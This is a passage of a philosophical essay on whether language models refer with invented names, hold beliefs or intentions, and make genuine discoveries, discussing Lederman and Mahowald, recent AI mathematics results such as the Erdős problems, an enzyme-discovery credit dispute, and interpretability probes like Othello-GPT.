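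Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe an experiment that Lederman and Mahowald rely on. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick made grids out of text characters and showed models examples of how words such as "left" or "north" applied to the position of a special character. GPT-3 could then apply such words in grids it hadn't seen, including rotated ones. But these words already existed, and the examples showed the model how to use them, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can describe a new picture than that it can invent names for the picture's parts.

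An easy, direct test would be to ask the model, after it has named the parts, to redraw the picture without Velloe, and check whether the wave it gave that name disappears. If it removed the correct part from 98 out of 100 pictures, we could be confident that it was using its names consistently.

Using names consistently wouldn't by itself show that the model intended anything by them. *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation* (2019) describes a much simpler way to achieve consistency. The system first writes a story with placeholders such as "ent0" for its characters. A second model then replaces each placeholder with a name or another expression that suits the context. The placeholders show which character is which, and few people would say that the system intended to name anyone.

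### Can a new name inherit its reference?

On Lederman and Mahowald's account, causal sensitivity to the training data explains why "Marion Starlight died in 1794" is intelligible. It doesn't explain whom the sentence is about, since an intelligible sentence can contain a name that refers to nobody, as sentences in novels do. The prompt doesn't explain this either, because it contains neither the new name nor the old one.

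However, they may give up on inheritance too quickly in the Starlight case. Imagine a faulty photocopier that moves every letter of a name one place forward in the alphabet, so that "Robespierre" comes out as "Spcftqjfssf". Nobody has used that string to refer to anyone, but it is natural to say the copies are still about Robespierre, because each garbled name comes from one that referred to him. If so, a name can inherit its reference from a name with a different spelling.

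"Marion Starlight" might inherit its reference from "Robespierre" in a similar way. If the developers had removed every text about Robespierre from the training data, the model would presumably have described somebody else under the name "Marion Starlight". What it wrote therefore depends on earlier references to him. This dependence is looser than a photocopier's, because the model didn't replace one name with another in an existing text. It is hard to say how loose the dependence can get before the reference is lost. This explanation can't apply to the picture, because the star has no earlier name.

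### Rewards for telling the truth

If a new name's reference doesn't come from the training data, it might come from the intentions of the people who rate the model's answers, make the model, write the prompt or read the output. Lederman and Mahowald give a counterexample to each possibility.

The proposal about raters comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière. They ask whether anything in a model is about the world in its own right, or only because people interpret it that way. In their view, a state inside a system is about something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so.

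Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can meet the first condition by learning from text, which is how most people learn about enriched uranium. The second condition is harder to meet, because a state whose only function is to help predict the next word can fail only by predicting the wrong word. Training on human feedback changes this, because raters usually judge answers partly on whether they are true. This gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false one counts as a misrepresentation of the world and not just as an unlikely string.

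The theory suggests that "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre if the model wrote the name because of a state whose function is to carry information about him. That particular state has to determine who the name refers to. A general reward for truth isn't enough, because "Marion Starlight died in 1794" can't be true or false of anyone until the name refers to someone.

Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this kind of training also produce text that seems meaningful. They conjecture that such models could do the naming tasks well enough to give us equally good reason to think the names they invent refer.

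This objection is weaker than it seems, because Coelho Mollo and Millière don't restrict reference to models trained on human feedback. They suggest that a prompt containing worked examples can set a standard of truth for the length of a conversation. More speculatively, they suggest that a model trained only to predict moves in a board game may come to represent the board. The Starlight prompt includes a demand for true facts but no examples, so it doesn't quite fit either suggestion. A picture made of text characters is more like a board game, because the text contains everything in the picture.

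Coelho Mollo and Millière keep both parts of this position in a later blog post on the final version of their paper. They call fine-tuning their most straightforward argument and say, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Cojocariu replies in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the problem remains unsolved.

A bibliotechnist could accept the theory without attributing attitudes to models, because its proponents deny that having states about the world entails having a mind or understanding language. But what a new name refers to would then depend on the function of the model's own states, which would make the model quite unlike a photocopier.

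### The makers' intentions

The maker's general intention explains what a thermometer's display refers to, and it can also explain what some new names refer to. A program that prints arithmetic exercises might produce "Let k = 7. What is 3k?", with a different number each time. Here "k" refers to 7 and the answer is 21, although neither the program nor any person intended "k" to stand for 7 in particular.

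*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives a similar example. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's computer sends messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message is for only one of them, even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The general intentions of the bank's staff and programmers, together with the form each Samuel filled in, are enough to settle which man it is for. But no one filled in a form for Marion Starlight, so the intention of the model's makers would have to be wider, perhaps that any name the model introduces should refer to whatever the text describes.

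Lederman and Mahowald object that developers can make the same model for different reasons. Suppose Team A builds a model to measure the probabilities of sentences for use in other software, and Team B builds an identical one as a chatbot. If the developers' intentions determined what a name refers to, "Marion Starlight" would refer to Robespierre when Team B's model produced it but not when Team A's did, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd.

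A defender could accept the result, since identical marks can differ in meaning when their histories differ. Or they could say that a person who starts chatting with Team A's model is putting it to a new use, and so supplies the intention that Team A lacked.

### The user's intentions

That person's intention might be enough by itself. The user in the Starlight task wants the model to invent a name and the name to refer to somebody. Similarly, parents might let their daughter's class choose the baby's name by drawing lots. The draw has no intentions, but the name would still refer to the baby because the parents intend it to.

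Unlike the parents, the user doesn't know who will have the name. The user could intend it to refer to whoever the model has in mind, but this works only if the model has someone in mind, which a bibliotechnist denies. Lederman and Mahowald consider a better version, in which the user intends the name to refer to the person the surrounding text describes best.

In their counterexample, a unigram model replaces the user. It feeds random words to a language model, and by an enormous fluke they match the Starlight prompt word for word. The language model answers as before. Nobody intended anything by the prompt, but Lederman and Mahowald still judge that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.

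Intuition is hard to rely on here. On their own account, the random prompt is as meaningless as sentences that the wind leaves in the sand, yet a name in the reply is supposed to refer. If their judgement still seems right, it is probably because the model learned about Robespierre from people who wrote about him. That would suggest the training data contributes more to the new name's reference than they allow.

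A more ordinary version of the case doesn't need a fluke. Suppose one language model writes thousands of prompts overnight for another, including a request for a riddle about a historical figure. No person has thought about that prompt or formed an intention about the names in the answer. But someone set up the process, and an intention about the whole batch may cover each name in it, as the thermometer maker's intention covers every reading.

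### The reader's intentions

Lederman and Mahowald think the most promising option for bibliotechnists who want to say that the new names refer is a theory from Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. Roughly, on this theory, what a text means depends on how readers would understand it. On a simple version, if the wind formed the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" in the sand, it would mean the same as an identical sentence that a Shakespeare enthusiast wrote nearby, because readers would understand both the same way.

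On Cappelen and Dever's own version, the correct interpretation is the one that gives readers the most knowledge. The wind could just as easily have formed the date 1654, so nobody can learn Shakespeare's date of birth from its sentence, which presumably has no meaning. By contrast, a reader who takes the Starlight text to be about Robespierre will learn that he died in the Thermidorian Reaction. A reader who takes it to be about Georges Danton will believe something false, because Danton was guillotined more than three months earlier. The theory therefore favours the Robespierre interpretation.

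Lederman and Mahowald reply with a frog. Suppose that a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and that the croak sounded like the English word "rain". People could learn about the next day's weather by interpreting it as that word, so the theory seems to imply that the frog's croak has linguistic meaning. Intuitively it doesn't. It is a sign of rain in the way that smoke is a sign of fire, which the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning. (Lederman and Mahowald also consider a bibliotechnism on which generated text has only natural meaning, but it is unclear what such text would be a sign of.)

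The frog is a good counterexample to the theory as Lederman and Mahowald state it, but a bibliotechnist could repair the theory with bibliotechnism's own account of copying. No chain of copying connects the croak with anybody's use of the word "rain", so the croak isn't an occurrence of that word. The words around "Marion Starlight", however, do come from English speakers. A bibliotechnist could therefore say that readers' knowledge determines a new name's reference only when the rest of the text already has a meaning, which excludes both the frog and the wind. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that such a repair is impossible, only that somebody still has to provide one.

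### Names that refer to nothing

Bibliotechnists could instead accept that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply. It keeps their account of most generated text, so it is a smaller concession than saying that models never produce anything meaningful. But it still implies that some text means less than it appears to, and they count the appearance of meaning as some evidence of meaning.

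The problem may be smaller than they suggest. Suppose the user guesses Robespierre, the model confirms it, and the user asks, "Was Starlight a lawyer?" The user now intends the name to refer to Robespierre. The model can copy it from the question, and from then on the name inherits its reference in the usual way. Only the occurrences before someone adopted the name would refer to no one.

Even for those early occurrences, the text would keep most of its value. It would still describe a revolutionary who sat on the Committee of Public Safety, and a reader could work out that Robespierre fits the description. But the reply awkwardly implies that the model broke its instruction to give true facts about a real person, however accurate its sentences seemed. The implication is stranger for the picture, where "Velloe is the wave nearest the tent" looks plainly true to anyone who can see the drawing.

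### Naming without an intention

Anyone who thinks the names refer but models have no attitudes needs a theory that allows something without attitudes to introduce a name. Lederman and Mahowald mention work by Henry Jackman, Louis de Rosset, Jussi Haukioja and Eliot Michaelson as a possible starting point.

Jackman defends temporal externalism, the view that what a word means now can depend partly on how people use it later. If historians adopted "Marion Starlight" as a nickname for Robespierre, perhaps it referred to him from the beginning. This would explain why the name seems to refer once the user has guessed correctly, but it wouldn't explain how the name could refer in a riddle that nobody reads.

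The history of "Madagascar" also suggests that a name can get a new bearer without anyone intending to give it one. According to Gareth Evans, the name originally applied to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and, without deciding to rename anything, used the name for the island, as everyone does now. But he and later travellers did intend to talk about the island, so the example doesn't show that a name can get a new bearer without any intentions at all.

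Perhaps the simplest proposal is that an invented name abbreviates a description. If "Tarn" is short for "the star above the tent", its reference depends only on the meanings of "star", "above" and "tent" and on what the picture contains. The model got those words from people. On this proposal, the name's reference needs no more explanation than the phrase's, and the phrase could also refer to something nobody had seen before.

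Kripke argued that ordinary names aren't abbreviated descriptions, but he allowed that a description can determine what a new name refers to. For example, before anyone had seen Neptune, Urbain Le Verrier could have used "Neptune" to name whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT treats all names more or less as descriptions, even though people don't.

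The proposal works well for the star but less well for Marion Starlight. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety, and both died with Robespierre. According to the fuller version of the text in Lederman and Mahowald's preprint, Starlight's pamphlet also argued for the rights of the third estate. That sounds more like the abbé Sieyès, who wrote *What Is the Third Estate?* and outlived Robespierre by more than forty years. If the name abbreviates everything the model wrote about Starlight, that description may fit nobody exactly. We could say that the name refers to whoever fits best, but then we couldn't say that the model had made a mistake about Robespierre in a text that fitted Saint-Just slightly better. In this case, it seems better to say that the name inherits its referent from earlier references to Robespierre.

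A supporter of the standard theory will also ask what makes "Tarn" an abbreviation for that description. When a person writes "I'll call this star Tarn", the person's intention makes it one. A bibliotechnist could answer that the conventions of English make it one, whoever or whatever produces the sentence. Introducing a name would then depend on conventions that the model learned from human text, much as the rest of its output does. This would change the standard theory, though perhaps only modestly.

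### From invented names to attitudes

If models have attitudes, none of this is necessary, because the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre and "Tarn" to refer to the star, and the names refer for the same reason that people's new names do. Lederman and Mahowald base an argument for attitudes on this explanation, but the argument differs between the preprint and the published paper.

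In the preprint, Lederman and Mahowald argue from the model's behaviour. If the model intends "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre, that explains what it wrote and predicts how it would answer further questions. For example, it should say no if asked whether Starlight lived to see Napoleon crowned in 1804. Interpretationists regard a good explanation of this kind as direct evidence of the intention. So anyone who has some confidence in interpretationism, and agrees that it has this consequence, should become more confident that models have attitudes.

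Some invented numbers show how much more. Suppose that someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. If it is true, she thinks the probability that models have attitudes is 0.5, and if it is false, 0.1. Her overall confidence that models have attitudes is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

The invented names then persuade her that, if interpretationism is true, the probability is 0.8. If nothing else changes, her overall confidence becomes

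0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

Her confidence has risen, but she still thinks that models probably have no attitudes. Even if she became certain that models have attitudes on an interpretationist view, her overall confidence would reach only 0.37. It could go higher only if she became more confident in interpretationism or found evidence that also counts on other theories. Lederman and Mahowald say that some of those theories, including versions of functionalism, would also treat the model's behaviour as evidence, in which case the 0.1 should rise too. If a model's conversations about Lu the history professor had already raised her confidence to 0.79 on the interpretationist view, the invented names would add only 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.003, to her overall confidence.

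The published argument depends more on reference:

1. Models seem to introduce new names that refer to things.
2. If models have attitudes, standard theories of naming explain how.
3. If they don't, we must either change our theory of meaning significantly or deny that the names refer.
4. Therefore, the new names should make us more confident that models have attitudes.

Lederman and Mahowald then present interpretationism as a theory that is attractive on independent grounds and predicts such attitudes. They conclude that the names are some evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions "as these attitudes are understood by interpretationists", which is a slightly narrower conclusion than the preprint's.

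This version has the advantage that someone who rejects interpretationism can still feel its force. Its weakness is the intuition that the names refer, which also supports the cases of Team A's model and the random prompt. Suppose that someone starts at 0.22 and thinks the names would refer with probability 0.9 if models had attitudes and 0.5 if they didn't. Learning that the names do refer would raise her confidence to

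(0.22 × 0.9) ÷ (0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34.

But nobody can observe that a name refers. We have only the text and our impression that it is about Robespierre. A sceptic can say that such fluent text would be almost as likely to give us this impression if models had no attitudes, with a probability of, say, 0.9 rather than 0.95. The same calculation then raises her probability that models have attitudes from 0.22 to only 0.23.

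The sceptic can't dismiss the preprint's argument this way, because the argument depends on how the model goes on using the name, whether or not the name refers to anyone. He would have to reject interpretationism, or explain the model's further answers at least as well without mentioning intentions.

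## Whether models only pass on what people already knew

"Marion Starlight" was a new name, but the facts the model gave about its bearer were in history books. We would expect this if models only pass on what people have already found out, which is one of the claims people make when they call models cultural technologies.

New sentences don't count against this claim, because a sentence can be new without adding to what anyone knows, as in a limerick about Shakespeare's tax returns. New combinations of known ideas are harder to classify. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, tend to have viscous blood. Without doing any experiments, he suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial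 later supported him. Both findings had already been published, but as far as he could tell nobody had connected them. If a model made such a suggestion, some people would call it a discovery, and others would say that humanity already had the knowledge and the model had only retrieved it.

A clearer counterexample would be a result that was checked independently of the model and was not already in the literature, even as pieces that were easy to combine. The check is necessary because even a unigram model will produce a new and true statement if it runs long enough.

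### Drawing a circle with a teapot

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper that Farrell summarises. They compared children and adults with language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and some of its predecessors.

One set of questions was about tools. For a compass for drawing circles, the choices were a ruler, a teapot with a round base and a stove. To test imitation, the experimenters asked which object goes best with the compass. They expected the ruler, because people often use or mention the two together. To test innovation, they asked which object would help someone draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is little use for this, but one can trace around the teapot. Children and adults did well on both questions. The models did nearly as well as people on the first question but worse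 on the second, where they often chose the ruler again. GPT-4 came much closer to the children's performance than the oldest OpenAI model tested.

The other experiments used an on-screen machine that lights up when the right objects are placed on it, either a single object of the right kind or a combination. Young children worked out which rule applied by trying objects. Models that received the evidence as text did worse. Yiu and colleagues concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of language and images to do what a child can do, though they qualified their title with "yet".

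These experiments show what models could do in 2023. GPT-4 already differed from its predecessors, which was a reason not to treat the result as a permanent limit. The answer to the teapot question has been on the Web for years and a current model may simply repeat it, so a fair retest would need new objects.

Even with new objects, the tool questions test something weaker than discovery. Every adult knows that one can trace around a round object, so a model that chose the teapot would be applying common knowledge to an unusual request. Its answers to such questions don't show whether it can find something people didn't know, such as a new theorem.

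### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a better test, because the training data can't contain a solution that doesn't exist. Many attempts have focused on problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,200 of them and records which are still open.

A model's literature search can be mistaken for a discovery. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found solutions in published papers that Bloom hadn't known about, which is useful work of the kind a good librarian does.

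Bloom later chose 68 open conjectures for a stricter test, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. He picked only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. As Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with 72 hours and $300 worth of computing. It has no internet access but can consult a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

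Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, settled two of the 68 problems and four other models settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Getting the five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, because most attempts failed.

One of the extra three was perhaps the oldest open Erdős problem, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The powers of two have this property. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give every total from 0 to 15 in only one way. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have the property, and their largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best sets that people had found brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra's proof shows that it can get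 as close to zero as we like if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

It would be hard to describe this as passing on what people knew. Erdős had conjectured the opposite, and the strongest theorem people had proved was a slightly weaker version of his conjecture. No solution to any of the 68 problems was known in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives June 2026 as the latest published training cutoff of any model it had tested.

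Adamczewski and Bloom take seriously the possibility that Astra only recombined known techniques. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a range of cases. At one end, a model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it recombines known results in a way that would count as legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom say it's hard to tell how novel a solution is, because a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed, and because experts have not yet properly absorbed Astra's proofs. Many of the Erdős problems that earlier models solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to familiar methods.

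But people also solve problems mainly by recombining what others have taught them. If recombination is only transmission, most mathematicians only transmit mathematics. A defender of the claim that models only transmit knowledge could accept that, but the claim would no longer distinguish models from people, which was the reason for making it.

Two out of 68 is a low rate, although a model may find a correct argument and run out of money before it finishes translating the argument into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the test measures only the ability to solve problems, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder.

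### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unnamed, unreleased model. According to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* in International Business Times, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If most of these hold up, models have gone from making a few isolated discoveries to making hundreds. By 29 October Epoch AI counted 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved, many of them through this release.

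It is less clear how far to trust the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the results without a Lean version may be wrong. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

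Even after a proof passes a Lean check, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the Lean proof is the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code didn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two.

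The size of the model's contribution also depends on how much people helped. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating this as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. If a prompt contained the main idea of a proof, the model's contribution would be much smaller. Several mathematicians, however, suspect that the model did more than OpenAI has described. Some of the questions are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that these mathematicians doubt anyone at the company would have thought of them, and suggest that the model posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American* on this point.

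Some of the papers are so badly written that it is unclear whether anyone has learned much from them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, tried to read the paper and said that at a journal it would have gone "straight into the bin". If Lean accepts the proof in such a paper, mathematicians can know that the theorem is true without knowing why. This is an odd failure for a cultural technology, because the model has produced a new result but passes it on poorly.

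### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Everyone agrees that the Erdős problems had not been solved before. A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is a harder case, because a group of biologists say they had already made it.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its model Claude needed only high-level direction from scientists. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents (in the software industry's sense) searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a string of short repeated sequences beside two genes, one for the enzyme and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles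 CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Anthropic's claim is narrower than its headline suggests. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Anthropic presents the wider system as new, including the repeats and the extra protein. Nobody knows yet what the system does. When Anthropic announced the results, other scientists hadn't reviewed them, and a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

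A few days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim in *The New York Times*, whose report also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said that his team had studied the system for four years. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, which summarises his remarks, the team had also used Anthropic's models regularly for three years and had thereby given the company important findings about the enzyme. Mestre wondered whether Claude had reached its result by its own reasoning or partly with the help of his team's unpublished findings. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biologists had no access to records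 of that input.

The dispute involves two easily confused questions: whether people already knew about the system, and whether Claude learned about it from them. Leibniz published the calculus after Newton had worked it out, but most historians think he didn't take it from Newton. Likewise, if Mestre's team knew about the repeats in 2024 and Claude later found them in the DNA database without any help, the team deserves credit for finding them first, but Claude didn't pass on the team's knowledge.

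To show that it did, Mestre would need dated conversations that mention the repeats or the second protein, since the enzyme alone was already in the literature. He would also need evidence that those conversations reached the agents that did the search, through training or otherwise. Anthropic could support its denial by letting outsiders inspect its training data and the agents' logs.

A more direct test would be to repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before the team's relevant conversations. If that version found the same repeats in eight runs out of ten, the conversations weren't necessary. If it never found them, the result would be ambiguous, because the newer version might simply be more capable. The best test would compare two models that differed only in whether their training data included the conversations, but training a large model twice to settle a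 question of credit would be very expensive.

Even if Anthropic is completely right, Claude relied on something that people had taught it. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeats, so anyone who knows its history has a reason to look closely at repeats beside an enzyme gene. But people had taught Claude only what sort of thing to look for. The repeats themselves were in viral DNA that a machine had read into a database, and no one had described them. Claude was therefore not just transmitting what people had taught it, just as a biologist who finds a new beetle with the help of a field guide is not just transmitting the guide.

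The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, have made a similar complaint about the result. They allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Researchers increasingly work out their ideas with chatbots, and disputes like these will be hard to settle as long as only the companies can see what went into their models.

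### Training on what works

A model trained only to predict words gets no reward for doing better than the people who wrote the text. If most of them repeat the myth about bulls, the model should repeat it too.

Training on problems with checkable answers changes the target. Suppose that people attack a certain kind of problem by method A nine times out of ten and by method B once. Method A works in 20 per cent of attempts and B in 80 per cent, but nobody has noticed. A model that imitates people will succeed in

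0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

of its attempts. Now let a program check the answers, keep the successful attempts, and train the model to imitate only those. Method B accounts for 0.08 of the 0.26, so the model will use it about 31 per cent of the time. After a second round the share is 64 per cent, and after a third it is 88 per cent, with a success rate of about 73 per cent. The model has picked up something that nobody wrote down, which is that B is the better method.

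Real training procedures are more complicated, but they matter to the claim that models only transmit. Training starts from what people wrote, then changes the model according to which of its attempts succeed. What people wrote remains important, because a model that never solved any of the problems would have no successful attempts to learn from. Models sometimes succeed because they have learned so much mathematics from people.

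OpenAI has described such training only in outline. In July 2025 it said an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the company credited a general method based on recent advances in reinforcement learning and said it hadn't trained the model specifically for the olympiad. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the later success with open problems came from rewards and how much from larger models or longer computation.

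Shalizi discussed training models away from the distribution of human text in a footnote, and he thought the possibilities were huge. His example was an artist whose image model trained almost entirely on its own earlier output. But in the main text he said that large models offer "stored and accumulated intellect" and not creative intelligence. The footnote fits the mathematical results better than the main text does.

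### New results and beliefs

Gopnik's followers can reply that people have always used tools to find new things. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could by hand. Nobody concluded that the computer was a mathematician. They could likewise say that Claude is a very good tool for sifting DNA, and that OpenAI's staff discovered hundreds of theorems by searching with a model.

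Farrell and colleagues allowed for this when they suggested that scientists could use models as maps for exploring unknown territory. Shalizi also noted that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things no individual mind could. He wrote in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that he had no idea what large models might achieve of this kind, if they could, and added, "Maybe we'll find out." The disproof of a conjecture from 1931 may be an example.

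The reply is reasonable, but its comparison with the four-colour theorem is imperfect. Appel and Haken had worked out the strategy of the proof and knew what the computer was checking. If OpenAI's account of its prompts is accurate, the model came up with the strategy after staff gave it a question. Accepting the reply also means giving up the claim that models only pass on what people know, and keeping only the more modest claim that they are cultural technologies in Lederman and Mahowald's sense, which can be true of models that also discover things.

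Discoveries alone don't show that models have beliefs either. A program that generated every possible string of symbols and ran each through Lean would eventually find a proof of every theorem that Lean can prove, without having beliefs about any of them. It would be useless in practice, because there are far too many strings to check. Astra has to choose promising steps, and how it chooses them, rather than the novelty of the result, is relevant to whether it has beliefs.

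When a model produces something new, it is harder to explain away its apparent beliefs as other people's. If a model says that Paris is the capital of France, we can attribute the belief to the millions of people who have written that. But Astra had no writer's proof to repeat when it argued that Erdős's conjecture was false. A bibliotechnist could still attribute the belief to an imaginary writer, but that writer would have to know something that no real mathematician did.

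## Whether anything inside a model works as a belief

To find out whether Astra believed its proof, an interpretationist would look at what else the model said and did. Many philosophers think such evidence isn't enough, partly because of cases like Blockhead, an imagined machine that looks up every answer. Representationalists, such as Fodor and Fred Dretske, look instead for an inner representation that plays the right part in reasoning and action.

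A library has something like the first half of this, since it contains the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but it does nothing with the sentence. If someone changes the year to 1574 in one biography, the rest of the library stays the same. But a librarian who comes to believe that the year was 1574 will also say that Shakespeare died at about 42 instead of 52, and she may wonder how he could have married in 1582, when he would have been about eight.

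Researchers can run a similar test on a language model because they can read and change every number inside it. These numbers include the parameters and the activations, which are temporary results the model computes in a series of steps, called layers, as it processes a text.

### What makes an inner state represent something

Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence that models meet each of the conditions that leading theories of representation impose. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data included neither the rules nor any mention of a board, but the model learned to produce mostly legal moves.

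According to informational theories, a state can represent something only if it carries information about it. Li and colleagues fitted a separate program, called a probe, to classify each of the 64 squares on an Othello board as black, white or empty from the model's activations alone. It was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A bibliotechnist can accept this, because books carry information too. The model might not even have computed the board position. Its activations could have recorded only the moves, and the probe could have learned enough about Othello to derive the position from them.

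Fodor also required that the state affect what the system does. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations to encode a different board. The model's predictions changed to suit the new board, even when the predicted moves were illegal in the actual game. So the model was using the information the probe had found.

This makes Othello-GPT different from a closed book, but perhaps still similar to a spreadsheet. When someone types a new price into a spreadsheet, the totals change, but nobody thinks the spreadsheet believes anything about prices. To distinguish a model from a spreadsheet, researchers would have to show that the model uses the same internal state for many purposes without a programmer having written a formula for each.

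Fodor also thought that representations must interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The evidence that they do so in language models is mixed. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When Li and colleagues left every game that began with one of them out of the training data, the model played just as well from that opening. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a model on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After much more training, it found a general method, which amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and rotating, and then discarded what it had memorised.

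However, later researchers suggested that Othello-GPT chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Lukas Berglund and colleagues also describe a "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" may be unable to say that B is A. Someone who believes that Mary is Tom's mother can normally say who Mary's son is, so a model that can't do this has something more like a stored sentence than a belief.

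Structural theories compare representations to maps, whose parts stand in the same relations as the places they depict. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that simple probes could recover the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a model trained only on text, and the results looked much like a map and a timeline. In their study using grids of text characters, Patel and Pavlick also gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for named reds, and it could then work out codes for blues. But an atlas also mirrors the world without having beliefs. The evidence against bibliotechnism would be stronger if researchers moved a city on the model's inner map and its answers about distances, time zones and train journeys all changed to match.

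Teleosemantic theories, such as the one that Coelho Mollo and Millière apply to models, add that a representation must have a function. For example, certain cells in a toad respond to small, dark, moving things, and they represent such things because responding to them helped the toad's ancestors catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training, like natural selection, sets a standard of success and failure, even though mutations are random and training adjusts parameters in a direction that reduces errors. However, a librarian who keeps the reference books that answer readers' questions and throws out the rest also gives the surviving books a function, without giving the library beliefs. The books' function would affect whether the library has beliefs only if the library itself also used the books.

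The most belief-like of the states they discuss are probabilities. Suppose that a machine has two hidden settings. It prints "a" 90 per cent of the time on the first and 30 per cent on the second, and at the start either setting is equally likely. After one "a", the probability that it is on the first setting is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Adam Shai and colleagues trained models on the output of more complicated machines of this kind. The models' activations encoded such probabilities, including information that the models didn't need to predict the next symbol. Mathematicians call a set of these probabilities a "belief state", but the name doesn't show that the models have beliefs, since a weather forecasting program also calculates probabilities for things it can't observe.

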